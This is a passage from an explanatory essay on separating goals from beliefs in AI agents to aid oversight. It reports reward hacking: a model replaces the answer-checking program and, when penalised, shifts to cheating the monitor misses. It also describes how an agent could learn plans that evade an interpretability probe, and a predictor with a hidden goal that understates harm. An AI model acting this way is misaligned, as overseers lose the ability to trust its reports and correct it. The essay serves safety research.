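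To track the model's decisions, they stopped it partway through its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. Changes in that preference rarely followed a corrected fact. The preferred move changed 682 times, and the accuracy of the model's answers about its surroundings changed alongside it only 14 times. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved into it anyway.

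Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice of move. When they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move that matched the prompt. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice always changed its preference when it had been less than 70% sure, and changed it 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preference about 10% of the time.

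Editing activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, as often as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 pieces of reasoning text with those from another decision worked 20.8% of the time at best. These edits may have had the wrong target, because the probe read from these activations how firmly the model had settled on a move, not which move it had settled on. The experiments show by intervention that the written reasoning drives action, but they show only that a probe can read the decoded beliefs.

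Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had more success with editing. They set up two competing answers to a question, for example by telling the model that the capital of France is New York. They measured each answer's strength by inserting the model's activations into a separate prompt and counting how often it then wrote "Paris" or "New York". Strengthening the representation of one answer steered the final answer in 67% to 85% of cases. This is evidence from intervention that such representations drive behaviour. But the action tested was stating the answer, which had nearly the same content as the belief. A harder test would require an agent to use the belief to pursue one of several goals.

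### Goal slots and tangled heuristics

Discussions of AI risk often assume that an AI has something like a goal slot and an engine that pursues whatever goal is in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He contrasts it with messy goal-directedness, which comes from a "tangled kludge" of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. In a messy agent, the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs or skills.

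Agents differ in how far they rely on clean reasoning about goals or on heuristics, and Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but she may also take a cookie as she passes the jar without having decided to. A wide variety of tasks favours clean reasoning about goals, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, but those instincts would mislead her if she moved to cryptocurrency.

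In one set of grids, GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a learned heuristic sometimes interfered with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

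The contrast matters most when developers want to change an agent's goal. In a clean agent, training could rewrite the slot, and the engine would immediately pursue the new goal. In a messy one, training might have to change tastes, heuristics and habits of attention throughout the network. An agent's skills may also depend on its values. Carlsmith imagines two equally fit and intelligent people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to earn money for animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down. If AI systems are like this, developers cannot assume that an agent would perform equally well with a different goal.

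### Three tests of a claimed separation

If a developer claims that a tea robot's network represents goals and beliefs separately, an engineer can test this by changing one and measuring whether the other changes.

One test of whether goals and beliefs are separate is to change the goal and check that the beliefs stay the same. The engineer replaces tea with coffee and checks that the robot is still as confident that there is milk in the fridge. She has to take the reading before the robot moves and sees anything new. She also needs a probe trained on examples with many different goals, or a change in the reading might only mean that the probe had stopped working. A belief that becomes harder to read isn't necessarily a failure, because the robot may represent less of what its new goal doesn't require. People in Ho and colleagues' mazes similarly overlooked obstacles that didn't matter to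 their route.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran a similar experiment, varying the instructions that accompanied a false claim. They scored the balance between the true and false answers from 1, if only the true one was decodable, to −1, if only the false one was. The median score for Google's Gemma model was −0.01 when it was told to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when it was told to trust the user. An instruction about how to answer therefore changed a representation that the researchers count as a belief. But they averaged over the model's reasoning, which also differed between the two conditions, so the result doesn't show that the instruction changed the belief directly.

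The engineer can also edit one of the robot's beliefs and check that its goal stays the same. Suppose she makes it believe that the milk is at the neighbour's. The robot should go next door and still want milky tea. Going next door doesn't prove that it still wants tea, because the edit might have given it a desire to visit the neighbour. She can check by offering it milk on the way. If it still wants tea, it will take the milk and turn back. She should avoid beliefs that would properly end the errand, such as that the tea is already on the desk. She also needs to try random edits of the same size, as the Sokoban and belief-action studies did. Without that comparison, a 3.6% success rate might have looked like a small amount of control.

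*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a version of this test for a model that infers another agent's beliefs and desires from its movements. The researchers edit the model's belief or desire channel and record which goal it then predicts. They also give a simulated agent the same edited belief or desire and record which goal it chooses. Checking whether the two goals match is stricter than checking only whether the prediction changes.

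The engineer can also retrain the robot's goal and measure how much its beliefs change. Training can alter any part of a shared network, so this test can reveal connections that a single edit misses. She rewards the robot for making coffee until it prefers coffee, then measures its beliefs about the flat again. New evidence should change some beliefs, so she checks only facts about which the training gave none. She also trains a copy for the same number of steps without changing its goal. If the robot's confidence that there is milk in the fridge falls from 80% to 70%, and the copy's falls to 79%, about nine points of the ten-point drop come from the new goal. She can then do the reverse by training the original robot to predict a different flat and checking whether it still prefers tea when tea and coffee are equally easy to make.

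A planner with a frozen world model, such as the one in *V-JEPA 2*, passes the first half of this test by design. In a messy agent, training either the goals or the beliefs would probably change the other. A network can pass the first two tests but fail the third if its goals and beliefs are separate when they are edited but the next round of training changes both. Its engineers would then have to repeat the tests after every update.

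## What separation does for oversight and control

Suppose the tea robot has started hiding broken mugs under the rug. An engineer has a probe that reads from the robot's activations whether it believes it has hidden something, so she considers taking points away whenever the reading is high. Whether this makes the robot more honest depends on which parts of the robot the penalty can change.

### Correcting goals without spoiling beliefs

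Byrnes calls this interpretability-in-the-loop training, because a reading of the model's internal states feeds into its reward. He agrees with critics such as Yudkowsky that it is a bad idea when the same reward trains the whole network. The robot can then earn more points either by no longer hiding mugs or by representing the same belief in a form the probe doesn't detect.

The robot's total reward J is the points r for the errand minus a penalty λ times the probe's reading b·h of the activations h:

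J = r − λ(b·h)

Write θ_B for the parameters that produce the robot's beliefs. In the simplest case, training follows the slope of J, and its push on θ_B includes the term

−λ b·(∂h/∂θ_B)

This term lowers the reading whether or not there is a mug under the rug. Suppose λ is 2 and the reading is 3 when the robot has hidden a mug. The robot then loses 6 points. If training moves the belief into a direction perpendicular to b, the reading falls to 0 and the robot loses no points, even though the mug is still under the rug.

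Byrnes instead proposes training beliefs only on prediction errors and using reward to train only desires, which score the robot's thoughts and plans. The harmful term then can't change the robot's beliefs. The penalty lowers the score of hiding mugs, but the robot's belief about the rug is still trained to predict what the camera will show when someone lifts it. Byrnes takes the idea from compassion, in which believing that a distant friend is suffering is enough to trigger distress, but the distress doesn't directly change the belief.

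In a February 2026 correction, Byrnes added that reward can't directly create a plan that evades the probe, but will make such a plan more common if the robot finds one by accident. Suppose telling the owner about a broken mug earns 6 points, and hiding it under the rug earns 4, which is 10 minus a 6-point penalty from the probe. Pushing the pieces behind the fridge earns the full 10, because the robot thinks of this as tidying and the probe doesn't react. If each attempt moves a plan's score halfway to the reward it earned, two accidental attempts raise this plan's score from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5. The robot now prefers it to telling the owner. A plan that only partly evades the probe can also earn slightly more than the others, so the robot may learn to evade the probe gradually.

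Byrnes still considers this approach less obviously doomed than training the whole network on the reading, though he doesn't offer it as a complete solution. Selecting among existing plans does seem to be a weaker pressure than reshaping the beliefs. But it is still a pressure, so the engineer should keep a second probe that never affects the reward and check whether the two probes continue to agree.

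The approach also requires the engineer to know which parameters hold the desires. It isn't clear that a language model has any parameters that hold desires but not beliefs. If it doesn't, she might have to create such parameters during training, without making the model much less capable.

### Choosing which parameters learn from which examples

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that could help. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the network to work out how each parameter contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by weights α, which the engineer chooses for each training example:

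∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ (∂̃L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

Here L is the error, v is one unit of the network, and the sum covers every unit u that v feeds into. The tilde marks the altered signal. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an α is 0, no learning signal from the example passes back through that connection. The α values affect only what the network learns from the example, not its output for that example.

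Cloud and colleagues used this to separate two behaviours in an agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares. They wanted it to go to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but they could check which one it had reached only in some runs. The agent could tell which squares they could check. Its network had one module for each destination. Runs they could check trained only the module for the destination the agent had reached, while the other runs trained the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond module.

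When the researchers could check only 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. An agent trained on an ordinary penalty for ghosts learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could check and to visit nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

Routing can also affect unlabelled examples, an effect the researchers call absorption. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters so that the word "California" could influence only one of the numbers passing between certain layers. The model also came to use that number for "Oregon" and "Sacramento". The researchers think this happens because once one part of a network can handle a topic, it also reduces the error on related examples. If it removes 8 units of a 10-unit error, only 2 are left for the other parts to learn from.

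Deleting a separated region can also make a model worse at general text. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to one region and then deleted that region. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1.69 on virology and by 1.94 on general text, so the region had evidently held a lot of general ability too. They then gave the model a little more general training and two virology examples to relearn from. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology, but only 0.03 above it on general text.

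Later versions do less damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the model's learning of everything else by 6%. The model then needed 92 million tokens, or pieces of text, to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge after training. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge leaked into the wrong parts of larger models.

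Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave models a removable module for each of four specialised subjects. By removing different modules from one model, they could closely match five models trained separately on filtered data. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters. They haven't yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

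Most of these experiments separate one kind of knowledge from another. Removing everything a robot knows about gas hobs limits what it can do but doesn't change what it wants.

### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, came closer to separating motives. Their method, GRAFT, is for training in which a model can earn reward by cheating and a monitor catches only some of it. They add two sets of neurons to the model, which they call "retain" and "forget":

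1. The model attempts a task with both sets switched on, and the monitor checks the attempt.
2. If the monitor detects cheating, the attempt trains only the forget neurons. If not, it trains both sets.
3. The model also practises with the forget neurons switched off, usually on tasks that leave no room for cheating, so that it can work without them.
4. After training, the researchers delete the forget neurons.

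The monitor's verdict never changes how much reward an attempt earns, so the model gains nothing by fooling it.

In the main test, a model with 8 billion parameters had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code. It could also earn full reward in several dishonest ways, such as replacing the program that checked its answer. The monitor detected only one of them. The researchers compared how often the trained models cheated:

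| Training method | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Penalty whenever the monitor detects cheating | About 26% |
| Both sets of neurons, but no routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Almost none |

The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model learned another kind. An engineer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that this model was honest. Byrnes's argument concerns a similar pressure, although this monitor checked the model's code, not its beliefs. On puzzles where cheating was impossible, training raised the GRAFT model's solve rate by about 16 percentage points, roughly matching the best alternative.

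The researchers also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions involved cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated about 30% of the time. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction may not be desirable in practice. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the methods are hard to tell apart. The researchers also trained each model only once.

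GRAFT often leaves a model worse at its task than a penalty does. Honest attempts train both sets of neurons, so some useful skill can end up in the forget neurons and be lost when those neurons are removed. Cheating that the monitor misses also trains both sets, so the retain neurons may learn to cheat. If the model starts cheating every time, it has no honest attempts to learn from.

Nobody is sure why the method works as well as it does. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled examples mainly changed the parts they were meant to change, which supports the idea of absorption. Ward and colleagues did not see such a clear division in their exploratory tests. In the puzzle experiment, training may not have pushed the model towards other ways of cheating, because the detectable one already earned full reward.

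### Marking instructions and data differently

A robot also needs to know which of the sentences it encounters are requests. Suppose the owner asks it to read out the notes on the fridge, and one of them says "throw out the milk". The robot should learn that the note says this without adopting it as a goal. A language model receives both the owner's request and the note as text, and it initially represents a word by the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whichever of the two it appears in. It has to work out from context what to obey.

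Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave the words in data a different embedding from the words in instructions. Their method rotates the embedding of each word in the data by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The new embedding is perpendicular to the old one, because each pair of numbers contributes x₁(−x₂) + x₂x₁ = 0 to their dot product. The model can therefore detect a word's role from the first layer onwards. The surrounding software has to supply that role. For example, an email program could mark every message as data. The researchers then trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, without special safety training.

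ASIDE measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Compared with ordinary models trained on the same examples, ASIDE models scored higher in all six cases, by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the rotated embedding of an instruction in the data with the ordinary one, the model followed the instruction almost twice as often, so the rotation causes some of the improvement.

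The researchers also measured how often the models carried out instructions they were supposed to follow. Four models improved, but Mistral 7B fell from 45.0% to 25.3% and Llama 3.1 8B from 70.3% to 63.0%. Zverev and colleagues suspect the measure is unreliable for Mistral, which did slightly better on another test of usefulness. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.1, which did slightly worse on the other test too.

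*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that no model can guarantee the separation of instructions from data if it processes both through shared representations. The proof doesn't cover models with separate encoders or systems in which an outside program authorises actions. ASIDE's rotation also marks only input text, so it doesn't separate beliefs and goals that the model may have acquired during training.

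### Assembling an agent from parts

Engineers can also try to avoid giving any powerful component a goal of its own. An agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, and the ability to plan and act, but these can come from different people or machines. When a doctor treats an unconscious patient according to the patient's wishes, the patient supplies the goal and the doctor supplies everything else. A map application plans a route to a destination that its user chooses. When a robot makes tea, its owner could supply the goal, its world model the awareness, a separate planning service the steps, and its arm the ability to act.

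Separation makes oversight easier because an engineer can test each part by itself and read what passes between the parts. The engineer can also replace the planner without retraining the world model.

A strong planner might still have aims of its own. In principle it doesn't need any, since a person can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting it burgled. But the training that makes a planner capable might also make it prefer certain outcomes, or its developer might add such a preference deliberately. For example, it might favour plans that require the owner to consult it again.

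The engineer could look for such a preference by giving the planner 200 unrelated errands, each with two equally good plans, only one of which requires another consultation. An unbiased planner that chose at random would pick the plan with the consultation about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 7. A planner that picked it 130 times would almost certainly be biased. However, this test can find only preferences she thinks to look for, and a planner that recognised the test could behave differently.

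Passing information between the parts also takes time. If making a cup of tea requires 40 decisions and describing the kitchen to the planner takes a second each time, the descriptions add 40 seconds. Shorter descriptions are faster, but someone has to decide what to leave out, and that depends on the goal. If engineers train the parts together, the parts can learn what information to exchange, but they may then work badly if one of them is replaced. Dividing an agent this way therefore makes more sense for slow decisions that people want to check anyway, such as ordering a new boiler, than for fast ones, such as catching a falling mug.

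### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is leading an attempt to build a highly capable component without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed the system, called Scientist AI. It would help researchers understand the world, and it could also act as a guardrail on AI agents. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

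Fornasiere, Richardson, Bengio and colleagues say that agency depends on opportunities to act, direction towards goals, and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and increase only intelligence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the group doesn't start from a chatbot because developers train chatbots to please people. This training teaches chatbots to care about the effects of what they say, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals.

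At the centre of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which estimates how likely events are. Two features of its training are meant to keep goals out:

- Its training doesn't reward it for the consequences of its predictions. If it says that the milk has probably gone off, its score depends on whether the prediction is accurate and not on whether the owner then buys more.
- Its data include where each statement came from. Instead of "the milk is off", it learns that the neighbour wrote "the milk is off" on Tuesday. People's opinions and wishes then become facts about those people, and the Predictor has no need to adopt them.

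*AI Safety* (2026) describes how to use this Predictor in an agent. A separate program, the scaffold, holds the goal and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the consequences of each action, and another layer checks those estimates against fixed safety limits before allowing the action. If the robot's scaffold proposes carrying boiling water past the cat, the Predictor might put the chance of a scald at 2%. If the limit were 0.1%, the system would refuse, and the scaffold would have to propose another route.

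This pushes the scaffold toward actions whose danger the Predictor underestimates, much as planners exploit errors in a learned world model. Suppose the Predictor wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans. If the scaffold keeps revising a dangerous plan and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The designers could limit the number of attempts, or call in a person after several refusals.

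The Predictor could also acquire a hidden goal and underestimate harm on purpose. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case against this. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to coordinate falsely low estimates across many questions. According to the safety case, such patterns are rare when training begins, and training does nothing directly to encourage them. It includes a proof that a dangerous Predictor is therefore unlikely, given certain assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous Predictors are.

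The proof applies only if those assumptions hold, which people will need to check against real training runs. It also covers only goals that arise within the Predictor, so somebody could still connect an honest Predictor to a scaffold with a harmful goal. As of November 2026, LawZero was still building the system.

### World model, specification and verifier

Scientist AI estimates whether an action is safe. A guaranteed-safe design aims to prove it. The computer scientists David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Bengio, proposed this approach in 2024. It has three parts:

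- A world model predicts what the agent's actions will do, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A specification states in mathematical terms what the agent must not let happen.
- A verifier checks a proof that the agent's plan or policy meets the specification according to the world model.

As with the Lean proofs, the system that writes the plan can be as opaque as its developers like.

Suppose the specification says that the chance of scalding someone on any errand must be below one in 10,000. The verifier confirms that the chance is one in 100,000 for a ten-step plan, according to the world model. But the world model may be slightly wrong. If its probability for any event at each step can be off by as much as one in 10,000, the errors can add up over the ten steps:

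0.00001 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.00101

The real chance could therefore be as high as about one in 1,000, ten times the limit, even though the proof is correct. To keep the promise, the engineer would need a world model with an error below about one in 110,000 at each step, which seems very hard to establish for a flat with a cat in it.

The specification can also leave something out. If it covers scalds but not smoke, a verified plan may fill the kitchen with smoke. The verifier is the most advanced of the three parts, since programs like Lean's kernel can already check very large proofs. The complete design is still a research goal for general-purpose agents in the physical world, but it is more practical for narrow systems that engineers can already model accurately, such as a controller that limits a boiler's temperature.

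### When someone else replaces the goal

Making a robot's goal easy to correct also makes the robot easier to misuse. If the owner can change the goal in a second, so can a burglar who gets access to the robot, which will then use its accurate world model and competent planner to work for the burglar.

The forum post *FAQ* discusses this problem for "goal-agnostic" systems, which have no default preferences about the world. An example is a language model that can continue any kind of text and takes on a goal only when the prompt calls for one. The post distinguishes these systems from optimisers with a replaceable goal, but says people can still make them do harm. It describes a machine with a switch that selects either a program that does nothing or one that tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The machine has no goal until someone sets the switch, but that doesn't make it safe.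 The post therefore also requires that randomly sampled behaviour from the system almost never be that of a dangerous agent.

It adds that most users have little reason to make such a system pursue one goal relentlessly. People are bad at specifying goals precisely, so a powerful optimiser tends to give them something they didn't want, and they notice. This is a fair point about careless users, at least when the first mistake isn't a disaster. Malicious users are less likely to be deterred, because someone who wants to cause damage may be satisfied with almost any harmful result and so has less need to specify a goal precisely.

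An agent with entangled goals is harder to redirect because an intruder would have to retrain it, but its owner would also have to retrain it to correct a mistake. With a separate goal channel, an engineer can give people different permissions. For example, everyone in the flat could read the robot's current goal, but only the owner could change it, and a change involving the gas hob could require a second person's approval. These restrictions protect a robot whose software the engineer controls. They do much less for a model that anyone can download, since whoever has the files can remove the restrictions.

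In that case, developers can still limit what the model can do. With removable modules like those Roland and colleagues tested, a developer could delete the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject before release, so that a new goal couldn't draw on it. In their tests, retraining the deleted knowledge into a model was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen it. But a developer can't delete every ability that might be misused, because the model needs some of them whoever is giving it orders, as the robot needs to know how to boil water.
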